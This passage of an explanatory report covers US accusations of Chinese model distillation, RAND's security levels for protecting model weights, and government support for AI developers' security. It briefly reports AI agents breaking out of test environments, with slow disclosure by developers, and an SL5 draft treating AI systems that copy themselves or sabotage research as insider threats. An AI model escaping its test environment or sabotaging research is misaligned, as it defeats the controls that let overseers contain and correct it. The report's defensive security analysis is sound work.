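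China's embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. A spokesman, Liu Chang, dismissed the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. Moonshot had earlier denied that distillation caused the improvements in Kimi K3 and credited changes to the model's design. According to an American official, Chinese officials speaking privately in Chengdu defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

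### Is distillation the core of Chinese AI development?

The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the six companies' development strategy. An American official told Reuters that the US government considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave a figure for distillation's contribution.

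The best evidence for the American view is that Chinese companies appear to have been affected when distillation became harder. Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot reportedly turned to models from Google and Meta after it became harder to get answers from OpenAI's and Anthropic's, which it probably would not have done if it had gained little from them.

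The same report shows how much these companies depend on chips. Moonshot expected that losing its overseas computing power would lengthen the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Z.AI's source thought new American limits on such computing could delay GLM-5.5 until 2027. Meanwhile, Z.AI released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, and said a new design let it match models three or four times that size. If independent tests confirmed this, it would support the view that Chinese engineering also matters, although Z.AI could have used distillation for GLM-5.4 as well.

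The timing of Kimi K3's release is another reason for caution. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 dates from 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Even if Moonshot copied answers from Fable 5 throughout those five weeks, those answers could have affected only the last part of K3's training. Answers from older models might have contributed more.

Counting tokens does not resolve the dispute, because a fairly small number of good examples can have a large effect, as the comparison between the two Qwen models shows. If each of DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million, about 0.002% of the 14.8 trillion tokens on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. A proper test would train the same base model with and without the American answers and compare the two versions. Only the companies could do this with their real data, and they have no reason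 to publish the results.

The advisory claims more than the evidence supports. Distillation has probably saved several Chinese developers time and money in post-training, and some would struggle to keep up their pace without it. But there is no good public evidence that it explains most of their progress, and it cannot replace the computing needed for pretraining.

### Secretly altered answers

The three agencies recommended that American developers detect suspicious prompts and accounts, alter the answers their models give to suspected distillers, and share what they find with other developers and cloud companies. To detect suspicious accounts, they suggested looking for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage and groups of accounts that behave similarly.

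The proposal to alter answers is more controversial. A developer could give a suspected distiller shallower reasoning or a different style of answer without telling the account holder, who might otherwise switch to another account. The agencies wanted developers to tell safety researchers and outside testers about such changes. The Next Web objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know. If a developer with 10 million honest accounts wrongly suspected 0.2% of them, 20,000 innocent customers would get worse answers, nearly as many as the fraudulent accounts Anthropic counted in February.

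Sharing information should help, because distillers spread their requests over several companies. But SecureWorld pointed out that competing developers have no established way to share it, and that the agencies did not say who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would get.

Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the April plan would frighten Chinese laboratories. The delay at Z.AI suggests that technical defences have had more effect than he expected the plan to have. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic added another defence in October by stopping users from editing a conversation's history to extract Claude's reasoning. But Moonshot's reported switch to Google and Meta shows that such defences are limited when only some companies adopt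 them.

### Threats of sanctions

On 23 July the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when distillation amounted to theft. Companies on the Entity List need a licence to receive American technology, and the Commerce Department usually refuses it. CTB with Zhou Zhou found that the government had not listed any company over distillation by mid-October, and it does not appear to have done so by early December. Congress does not appear to have passed a law on distillation either.

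In November the Commerce Department blacklisted a company called Megaspeed and six affiliates over suspected diversion of chips to China, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of remote computing to Chinese companies, but it does not regulate the answers that models give.

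Fudan University had taken the American campaign against distillation as a sign that later controls would target models and algorithms more directly. The November rule, however, formally removed one such control, an export control on model weights that the Biden administration had introduced in January 2025, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule may still reduce distillation indirectly, because a developer needs chips to train the student model.

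## How well are developers protected against a state?

To get a whole model, rather than distil some of its abilities, a foreign service has to take the weights from the developer's machines. The usual scale for judging how hard that would be comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, rank developers by the strongest attacker they could probably keep out.

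### How RAND built the scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. They sorted attacks into five classes by the attacker's skill and resources, from an amateur's attempt to a top-priority operation by a leading cyber power. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, such as exploiting a software flaw, stealing a password, finding a forgotten copy on a poorly guarded server, tampering with a supplier's product, bribing an employee or seizing the building by force. Attackers had already used most of these methods in other thefts and break-ins. For a few, the researchers relied on experts who knew of secret uses or expected the method to become practical.

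The experts scored each method from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 for each class of attacker, assuming the target was an average technology company with basic security. Bribery scored 1 for the two weakest classes, 4 for the next two and 5 for the strongest. Getting a spy hired scored 1 for the three weakest classes, 3 for the next and 5 for the strongest. When RAND published the report, it gave the example that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software that runs a model, while a leading state would have more than an 80% chance.

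The researchers placed each defence at the lowest security level where attackers could use the method it blocks, then revised the lists with the experts. The lists are therefore informed opinion rather than measurement. The experts largely agreed about weak attackers but much less about states, and many of those with a national security background said most of the state attacks they knew about had never become public. This makes the requirements for SL4 and SL5 less certain than those for SL1 and SL2.

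### What each level requires

Each level includes everything required at the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Restricted and logged access to weights, two-step login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Most moderate or untargeted efforts by professional hackers | Weights only on servers, stronger encryption, outside security tests, a response team on call at all hours |
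| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A few central copies, software that lets staff use the weights without reading them, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state services | Physically separate machines for weights, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, about 100 security staff, four independent layers |
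| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or special sealed hardware, armed guards, no one working alone, tightly restricted suppliers, eight independent layers |

An independent layer is one that should hold even if all the others fail. SL4 and SL5 require several such layers because a leading state may have a stock of software flaws that nobody else knows about. Money spent on one kind of defence can't make up for a gap in another, since even an excellent firewall won't stop an employee from walking out with a copy of the weights.

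The difference between SL4 and SL5 is mainly how much a state wants a particular model. RAND thought the top cyber powers could each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but they reserve their greatest efforts for a handful of targets. A later draft standard compares one of these greatest efforts to 1,000 people working for years with up to $1 billion. RAND claimed only that SL5 could plausibly stop most of them, which is more cautious than its claims for the other levels.

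### What the main defences do

Reducing the number of people and machines with access to the weights protects against dishonest employees and hackers who have stolen an employee's login. At SL3, RAND suggests letting at most 100 people run their own code on the weights with limited output, 50 work directly with the weights on isolated machines, and 20 make copies. Everyone else can send the model questions or training examples through software that never releases the weights. Some of the experts wanted fewer people, in the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impossible.

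Confidential computing protects the weights from someone who controls the server, such as a hacker who has taken over its operating system. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a sealed area of the chip, which holds the key and runs only approved code. Before the chip receives the weights, it uses a cryptographic signature to prove what it is and what software it is running. RAND's experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing as the next step, but current chips fall short. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues note in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) that some of the protection in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and that chipmakers do not promise protection against physical attacks.

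Supply-chain control deals with flaws and implants in products the developer buys. At SL3, the developer keeps a list of all its software and expects any supplier with access to sensitive material to be as secure as it is. At SL4, experts also audit the code inside the hardware, and RAND considered network cards and graphics chips a particularly large gap. It also expected popular machine-learning software to fail a strict review, because each package depends on so many others. Thiergart and colleagues extend supply-chain control to training data, since an attacker could plant examples online that make a model misbehave. They would hold outside data in a separate area for screening, but acknowledge that no available method reliably catches a sophisticated attacker.

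Personnel vetting makes it harder for a foreign service to plant, bribe or blackmail an employee. RAND's SL3 includes background checks for all staff and extensive screening every six months for those with access to weights or sensitive systems. Repeated screening matters because people's circumstances change. Linwei Ding, for example, had been at Google for about three years when he began uploading its files. Colleagues can also spot warning signs. In almost 40% of the convictions in a US Defense Department study of employees who took data, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

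An isolated network has no connection to the internet, so a hacker abroad cannot log in directly. Attackers can still reach it through equipment and software that people carry in, which is how Stuxnet reached Iran's centrifuges. Computers also give off faint radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. Thiergart and colleagues therefore propose putting the isolated network in shielded, normally windowless rooms modelled on those where American officials handle their most secret intelligence.

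### How long would it take to copy a model?

Limits on outgoing data slow down a thief who has already got past the other defences. A model with two trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 2 terabytes. A connection of one gigabit a second carries 125 megabytes a second, so a thief could copy the model out in about 4.4 hours. If equipment at the edge of the network lets out only 50 gigabytes a day, the same theft takes 40 days.

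| Limit on outgoing data | Time to remove 2 TB |
|---|---|
| One gigabit a second | 4.4 hours |
| 50 GB a day | 40 days |
| 50 GB a month (RAND's figure for SL5) | 40 months |
| 5% of the weights a year (RAND's example for SL4) | 20 years |

For a model of this size, RAND's SL5 limit is looser than its example limit for SL4. But the SL4 limit applies to the protected machines' continuous network connections, while the SL5 limit applies to everything that leaves an isolated network, including discs and paper. SL5 also requires several people to approve each export.

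A limit that makes the theft take 40 days is useful only if somebody notices within that time, and RAND warns that most advanced intruders go undetected for years. A limit that makes it take 40 months is much stronger, because the model would be badly out of date by the time the thief finished. Compression weakens all such limits because it leaves the thief with less data to move.

The limit also has to allow for customer traffic. A written answer of about 1,000 tokens is roughly 4 kilobytes, so 50 GB is enough for 12.5 million answers a day. A research cluster could work within that, but one of the most popular chatbots might not, and images and video take far more space. This may partly explain why some of RAND's experts thought output limits extremely useful and nearly painless, while others considered them ineffective and very damaging to legitimate work. In May 2025 Anthropic said it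 had introduced preliminary limits of this kind, so at least one company with a popular model can operate under some version of them.

### Where Anthropic and OpenAI stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below RAND's SL3. Reuters could not verify the report independently, according to Daily Sabah. The RAND levels are a guide, not a certification scheme, so two competent assessors could rate the same company differently.

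Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, agreed with the low rating. She told the newspaper that the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well short of what would stop a state like China (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*). Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said they could do much more.

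Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments. OpenAI said security was a core priority and that it used several layers of protection, some involving AI, according to the Greek news site Newsit. Neither company disputed the rating in its reported reply.

The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic. Gupta reports that the company acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its protections were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and state hackers using advanced methods. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness. Anthropic also said it did not believe any leading developer had reached the necessary level of protection. That claim is less reliable, because Anthropic cannot inspect its competitors and looks better if they have the same problem.

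Falling just short of SL3 matters mainly because of insiders. RAND's SL2 does not cover them at all, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. A developer just below SL3 may therefore keep out most criminals but still be vulnerable to its own staff.

Security at the leading companies has probably improved since 2024, when RAND recommended seven urgent measures, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access and running insider-threat programmes. RAND said developers could introduce all seven within a year, but none was widely in use. Lisa Thiergart, the first author of the SL5 draft, said in an undated talk, *Security*, that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops. That practice would fail even SL2. The companies have not published a series of independent assessments, so outsiders can't measure any improvement.

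The *Financial Times* report came two days after the NSA warned that unpublished discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. Limits on outgoing data would probably not stop someone from stealing such a discovery. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* lists 44 ways to obtain secret research ideas and proposes a parallel set of five levels for protecting them. RAND says most frontier developers may already take the measures at the lower levels, but a company could protect its weights very well and still lose a valuable method.

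### What developers have promised

Many developers have published frameworks that call for stronger security as models' abilities become more dangerous. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale and recommended security of roughly SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Thiergart and colleagues consider the main case for SL5 to be a developer approaching full automation of AI research. If they are right, a company could follow Google's recommendation and still have security one level too low.

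*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian company Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. The scores cover all kinds of risk management, not just security, and assess what companies wrote rather than what they did. The median for risk treatment, which includes protection against theft, was 21%.

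The wording of companies' frameworks often leaves them free to decide later. Stelling and colleagues found phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" attached to major decisions, and several companies judged their own risk relative to their competitors', so they could all lower their standards together. Some commitments had weakened without a clear explanation. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard to exclude threats from some employees who already had access to systems that handle model weights, and later that month it announced it was applying the standard. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but vague wording makes a violation less likely.

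### What SL4 and SL5 would cost

No public estimate of the total cost appears to exist. According to RAND, SL3 needs a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the workforce, whichever is larger, and SL4 needs about 100 people, at least ten of them with direct experience of state hackers. Even at $1 million a year each, 100 specialists would cost $100 million a year, which is small compared with the billions of dollars' worth of hardware used in frontier training.

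Lost research time would probably cost more than the security team. If a developer spends $10 billion a year on computing and researchers, and new security rules make this spending 10% less productive, the loss is $1 billion a year, ten times the cost of the team. Both figures are assumptions, but they illustrate why a security chief may find it easier to get a larger budget than to change how researchers work.

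Some of the delays begin at SL3, which forbids tools from reading the weights directly outside an isolated or output-limited system. Many tools for finding errors or studying the inside of a model need to do this. At SL4, engineers must wait at least 24 hours before changing the code that controls access to weights, so that colleagues can spot a malicious change. At SL5, technicians may not connect outside equipment to the isolated network, even to repair a failed service. Rosen told the *Financial Times* that higher levels would slow the improvement of models and have a real economic cost, according to World Journal's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭中國駭客入侵風險高*.

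Some of the work cannot be sped up by spending more money. Chipmakers need years to add security features, so a developer that wants them has to request them before the chip's basic design is settled. Shielding and secure rooms are also much easier to build into a new data centre than to add to an existing one.

### Work towards SL5

In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, is trying to make it possible by 2028 or 2029. It wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so, but does not expect them to work at that level all the time.

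The task force's main public product is the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, published in March 2026. About 100 specialists, including security engineers from frontier developers, took part in the technical work. The draft covers only requirements that take years to prepare for, such as those for buildings and chips, and leaves most other measures to later versions. It counts AI systems that try to copy themselves or sabotage research as insider threats, but does not yet include specific defences against them.

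The draft tries to limit the damage to research by dividing the isolated network in two. Systems that handle the weights run in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Every program must be tested and cryptographically signed before it runs there, so researchers cannot write and run code interactively. In the rest of the network, which is also cut off from the internet, researchers and AI systems can try out new code more freely. A physical limit on each enclave's outgoing data is the last defence.

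This design causes a problem for developers that train one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange far more data than the limit allows. Under the draft, staff would carry large transfers between enclaves on encrypted drives, which Thiergart and colleagues accept might make such training impossible. They suggest one speculative alternative, in which sites would train separately and exchange their updates by courier once a day. They also leave open whether encrypted long-distance links can withstand attacks by a state, and whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government involvement.

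The most ambitious hardware for protecting weights is still only an idea. In 2024 RAND described a sealed device that would hold the weights, run the model and allow further training, but have no way to output the weights. RAND knew of no working example. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) still list a tamper-proof module for weights as something to design and build. The experts they consulted ranked the module eighth in importance, with confidential computing fourth and a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first.

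These documents are not fully independent of each other, because several people worked on more than one of them. Vijay Bolina, a former security chief at Google DeepMind, advised on the 2024 RAND report, contributed to the SL5 draft and co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. That paper's authors include three employees of Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers. They disclosed that several of the recommendations could bring the company business, and RAND had outside reviewers check for bias. The technical arguments may still be sound, but a small group of specialists is defining the problem and proposing the solutions.

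### Can a company work this way and stay competitive?

Sceptics can point out that a commercial model has to answer customers over the internet. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Some of its experts said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading cyber power. If those experts are right, a developer could slow down to improve security and still have its weights stolen.

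Supporters of stronger security reply that most staff and customers need a model's answers rather than its weights, so better interfaces could protect the weights without stopping most of the work. Thiergart and colleagues also expect more of a frontier model's value to come from internal research as AI systems take over more of that research. A developer could then keep its strongest model on an isolated network and sell a weaker one, but it would give up revenue, and a competitor might release an equally strong model first.

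SL3 seems compatible with a commercial pace, since Anthropic and OpenAI are reportedly close to it and still release new models frequently. SL4 uses more established technology than SL5 but would disrupt far more daily work than SL3. Nobody has publicly demonstrated SL5 for a commercially available model. AI tools might make code review and monitoring cheaper, but they may also help attackers.

CAISI's tests suggested an American lead over China of about eight months. If stronger security slowed American developers by 10%, that lead would shrink by 1.2 months a year. The theft of an up-to-date model could remove as much as eight months at once. By this rough calculation, which considers only the lead, the security would be worthwhile if it lowered the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 15 percentage points (1.2 divided by 8). Nobody outside the intelligence services has a good estimate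 of that chance, and the services may not have one either.

The calculation also treats American developers as if they acted together. A company that slows down alone loses customers to American competitors long before it loses the lead over China, and much of the harm from a theft falls on people outside the company. Gekker and colleagues therefore want public money for protections that no company can justify commercially.

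## What help does the state give developers?

American agencies can read a foreign service's messages, search a suspect's house and check a job applicant against secret files, which a developer cannot do even with its own security staff and equipment. Presidents Biden and Trump both told the agencies to use these powers to protect AI companies, and Congress has added its own instructions. Companies can refuse nearly all of this help, and the public can see little of it.

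### What a government has that a company lacks

A company's monitoring covers its own network and premises. Google, for example, reopened its inquiry into Linwei Ding only after an outsider reported his presentation to investors in Beijing. An intelligence service that intercepts messages abroad or has an informant in a foreign company may hear of such a meeting early, or learn which developer a foreign service plans to attack next.

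Agencies are also better at attribution, or working out who is behind an attack. A developer may trace copied files to a rented server in another country and get no further. Investigators can demand records from the hosting company if it is within reach of an American court, compare the intrusion with attacks on other victims, and check both against intercepted messages. The attacker's identity affects what the developer should do next, because a criminal who fails will probably move to an easier target, whereas a state that wants a particular model will probably try again. But agencies seldom publish their evidence, so a company usually has to accept their conclusion without being able to check it.

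American employers can check an applicant's criminal record and past jobs, but not intelligence files on the applicant's foreign contacts. Federal law also bars most private employers from using lie detectors, which the CIA and the NSA use routinely. Employers may not reject most permanent residents for lacking citizenship unless a law or government contract requires citizenship. An agency could check names for a developer. But if it replied only that someone was a risk, the developer could not test the claim or explain the rejection, and the applicant could not correct a mistake.

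Only the government can arrest a thief or impose sanctions. Arrests and sanctions do more to deter future thefts than to recover stolen secrets, because a copy may be abroad before the FBI makes an arrest. If a case goes to trial, the company's engineers may have to explain in court what made the files valuable, and prosecutors sometimes drop a charge rather than expose an intelligence source.

The state also employs specialist testers. Judging whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is correct requires classified knowledge that AI companies do not normally have, so NSM-25 gave that work to the Energy Department. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide versions with reduced safeguards or none, and testing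 these also gives an idea of what a thief could do with the weights. Microsoft said CAISI added scientific and national security expertise to its own testing. But in Gold (2026), *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said CAISI had far fewer staff and much less computing power than the companies.

### From Biden's lists to Trump's partnerships

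Section 3.2 of NSM-25, the Biden White House's memorandum, made protecting AI companies mainly the government's job. National Security Council staff and the DNI's office had 90 days to review intelligence priorities, and the review covered threats to chipmakers as well as AI developers. The DNI had 180 days to identify "critical nodes" in the AI supply chain and list the most plausible ways a foreign actor could disrupt or compromise them. Agencies then had to reduce those risks. A node might be a factory that makes most of the world's supply of one component, or a software package that every developer uses.

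A third instruction went to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a group of departments that reviews foreign investments and can recommend that the president block one. The committee was to consider whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques, better algorithms, hardware advances or critical technical artifacts such as weights. *Memorandum Outlines U.S. Government's Role in AI Development* (Parrish, Thomas and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2024) connected this to the gray-zone methods listed in NSM-25. Screening suits these methods because officials can stop a purchase without proving that anyone is spying.

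The 90-day deadline fell on 22 January 2025, two days after Trump took office, and the 180-day deadline on 22 April. It is not publicly known whether officials finished either task. NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, and its public text has no equivalent of the supply-chain list or the instruction on foreign investment. The committee can still examine such investments because its powers come from statute.

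Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 offers companies more direct help. The Trump White House gave the Secretaries of War and Energy, the DNI and the director of the NSA 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies through the AI Security Center. The partnerships may include:

- sharing threat intelligence
- joint red-team exercises, in which friendly attackers look for weaknesses in AI systems
- help with vetting staff
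- security research that companies cannot do alone
- better physical and cyber security for data centres
- technical support like that given to defence contractors

The last item could be practical. The NSA already offers defence contractors free services, such as blocking connections to known malicious websites and scanning internet-facing systems for weaknesses. A developer with only commercial customers would not normally qualify for them.

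The partnerships "may" include these things, so agencies could comply by exchanging a few threat reports. *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, stresses that the arrangement is voluntary, like the AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse proposed in the executive order of 2 June. A company that falls out with the government could still keep some of this help. NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but agencies may grant waivers of up to a year for certain reasons, including threat-intelligence sharing.

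The 120 days ended on 3 October 2026, and no agency appears to have announced a partnership under section 4(c) by then. That is weak evidence that none existed, because the NSA says little about the companies it works with. In late August, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency had a key role in the government's voluntary testing programme, but that its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. The distillation advisory of 8 September contained the kind of information section 4(c) describes, but the agencies published it rather than sharing it within a partnership.

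### The AI Security Center and its missing guidance

The NSA set up the AI Security Center in September 2023, within the part of the agency that already worked with companies on cyber security. The center cannot inspect a developer or order it to change anything. Its public work has mostly been guidance, written with other agencies and allies, on subjects such as protecting training data.

Section 6601 of the 2026 intelligence act requires the director of the NSA to identify weaknesses in cyber security and the AI supply chain, and to advise on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states. The Congressional Research Service described this requirement in *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (April 2026) but did not mention any finished guidance.

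It is unclear whether the guidance exists. Since April the NSA has co-written the distillation advisory and advice on responding to AI incidents. Judging by public reports, both cover part of the subject, but neither is a full guide to stopping a state from stealing weights or tampering with a model. The NSA may also have given developers guidance privately. Either way, the guidance would be advice that developers could ignore.

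### What the 2027 bill would add

Section 701 of the U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would give the NSA 180 days to start a three-year pilot programme for sharing intelligence with AI companies. The AI Security Center would pass on reports of foreign attempts to break into or sabotage AI systems, copy models through their interfaces, or use them for weapons design and hacking. It could brief companies individually or in groups.

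The center could not choose participants in a way that favoured one competitor, exclude a company for its political views or use the programme to set standards. Companies could use the intelligence only against malicious foreign activity. The information they gave in return would be exempt from public-records requests and would keep any trade-secret protection it had.

Under the bill, a company can join the pilot only if it is a "United States citizen", an odd test for a company, and provides AI models or infrastructure to an intelligence agency or the Defense Department. Read strictly, the second requirement would exclude a developer that sold only to the public, even if its weights were the ones foreign intelligence services most wanted. The Senate Intelligence Committee described the pilot as a programme for frontier AI developers, so the narrow wording may be a drafting mistake.

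Section 704 of the U.S. Senate bill would have the center run a test-bed, a secure computing environment where researchers from companies and universities could study AI security at a subsidised price. They could test an unreleased model there if its developer consented. The center could restrict what they published only to protect classified or proprietary information. It would share lessons with developers as voluntary guidance. Under the bill, the NSA would have to rely as far as possible on resources provided under President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump has since revoked, so it is uncertain how much of this computing would be available.

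Section 606 would protect the Commerce Department, which decides on chip exports and, through CAISI, handles unreleased models. The DNI would seek to open a counterintelligence office in the department's headquarters by 1 January 2028. The DNI would appoint its director for a three-year term to warn the Secretary of spying threats and get relevant intelligence to officials quickly. Developers would benefit indirectly, since a spy in the department might learn about several companies' models at once. The date is late, because CAISI had already completed more than 40 model evaluations by May 2026.

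A smaller measure, section 605, would send ten intelligence employees a year, two from each of five agencies, to work at technology companies and other outside organisations. They might return with a better idea of what information engineers need in a warning.

The House Intelligence Committee approved its own version on 20 July 2026. The committee says this version would write the AI Security Center's role into law, expand it, and strengthen requirements to share information about AI threats. A 2024 act already gives the center a legal basis, so expanding its role matters more than writing it into law.

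By August 2026 both versions had cleared their committees, and neither is known to have become law since. Congress passed the 2026 act in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. The 2027 provisions could also pass late in the year, in altered form, or not at all.

### How a warning can fail to reach an engineer

Suppose an informant in a foreign intelligence service tells the CIA that the service has the login of a contractor who maintains cooling equipment at an American developer's data centre. Existing rules could stop this warning from reaching the developer.

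The CIA would first have to decide that the warning was worth the risk to its source. If only five people in the foreign service know about the login, a sudden password change could expose the informant. American agencies have a formal duty to warn people of threats to kill, seriously injure or kidnap them, but that duty does not cover the theft of a company's secrets. Officials may also prefer to watch the intruders for a while to learn what else they want.

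Officials face a similar choice when they discover a software flaw. Through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, several agencies decide together whether to tell the product's maker or keep the flaw secret for use in American spying. Section 710 of the Senate bill would direct the NSA to evaluate whether this process identifies flaws in AI systems well enough.

If the CIA agrees to share the report, an analyst can write a tear line, a version that leaves out the source so that people with a lower clearance or none can read it. This may also remove details that the developer's engineers need. For example, the warning "A foreign state is interested in your suppliers' access" protects the informant but does not identify an account to block. A developer with 2,000 supplier accounts could reset them all, but would be unlikely to do so after every vague warning.

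The full report can go only to someone with a security clearance and a need to know. A company cannot apply for clearance on its own. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it, normally for classified work. The person cleared is often a security executive, who is not allowed to share the details with an uncleared engineer running the login system. An engineer who is a foreign citizen usually cannot get a clearance. Under section 701 the NSA could favour companies willing to have more cleared staff, but this would help only if those staff included people able to fix the problem.

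Lawyers may slow the developer's response to the warning. To find the intruders, the developer might need to monitor the contractor's traffic and send the logs to the FBI. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from many lawsuits over such monitoring and sharing. But the Congressional Research Service recorded that the act expired on 30 January 2026. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) said in November that the act would expire in December, which implies that Congress had renewed it in between. Companies cannot easily build a sharing system that depends on this protection if it keeps expiring.

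The developer may also want to warn competitors that use the same contractor. Lawyers worry that such contacts could breach competition law, because a discussion of security can turn into one about prices or release dates. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, and the 2015 act added an exemption, so warning competitors about a stolen login carries fairly little legal risk. The risk is less clear for distillation, because the act's definition of a cybersecurity threat leaves out conduct that only violates consumer terms of service, so the exemption might not cover a shared list of suspected distillers.

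Section 701 would solve only some of these problems. It would permit group briefings, but it contains no general protection from lawsuits and no exemption from competition law. A participating company would also need the NSA's permission to pass intelligence to anyone outside the programme, probably including, in this example, the contractor whose login the foreign service has.

CISA specialises in unclassified warnings that anyone can act on, and could do some of this work without clearances. But Geller (2026) found in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was absent from the government's latest AI security project in October.

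### The Disruptive Technology Strike Force

The Justice and Commerce Departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in February 2023 to stop hostile states from illegally acquiring American technology. It included the FBI, homeland security investigators and 14 US attorneys' offices in 12 metropolitan regions, according to the Justice Department's *Justice and Commerce Departments Announce Creation of Disruptive Technology Strike Force*. Its subjects included AI, supercomputers and quantum computing, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export control enforcement strike force expands*. The strike force paired prosecutors with export-control officials, who know which technology matters and which applicants want to ship it. The Justice Department coordinated its original charges against Ding through the strike force.

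The Trump administration has reportedly disbanded it. In reply to this and other criticisms, the White House cited a 42% rise in counterintelligence arrests in 2025. But that figure would include arrests unrelated to the export of AI technology, such as the arrest of a soldier for selling military secrets. The number of technology-theft and export cases before and after the closure would be a better measure, but the White House does not appear to have given it.

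Investigators and prosecutors keep their legal powers without a strike force, but they probably lose coordination and experience. The Commerce Department has lost experienced people elsewhere too. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in January that two key officials had been removed from the department's office for technology supply chains, a decision Sherman (2026) criticised in *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy*. The Justice Department's AI task force, announced in November, might restore some coordination, since the FBI has a seat on it.

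### Should the government require better security?

No federal law appears to require every frontier developer to protect its weights to a set standard. The government has more influence over its own suppliers. The 2026 defence act, for example, directs the Pentagon to develop physical and cyber security requirements for buying AI systems. The government can set such conditions without regulating AI generally, but a developer can avoid them by not selling to the Pentagon.

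Supporters of mandatory standards argue that a common rule would keep a careful company from falling behind, because its American competitors would bear the same costs. Voluntary partnerships, by contrast, attract companies that already take security seriously.

Companies' recent behaviour gives some support to this view. Constantin reports that OpenAI and other developers often took weeks or months to disclose that their AI agents had broken out of test environments, and that in some cases outside researchers found the incidents first. The charter of the White House's AI task force raises the question of whether to require developers to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. A reporting requirement would be a smaller step than a security standard. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, objected that the task force had no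 lasting strategy authorised by Congress.

One argument for voluntary standards is that AI hardware and attack methods change within months, so a detailed rule may be out of date when it takes effect. Companies may also tell an agency less about their weaknesses if it can fine them. In October 2026 Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, warned against overregulating AI and called for closer cooperation with industry to counter China, according to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026). Nobody has yet demonstrated SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, for a commercial model, so Congress cannot sensibly order companies to reach it.

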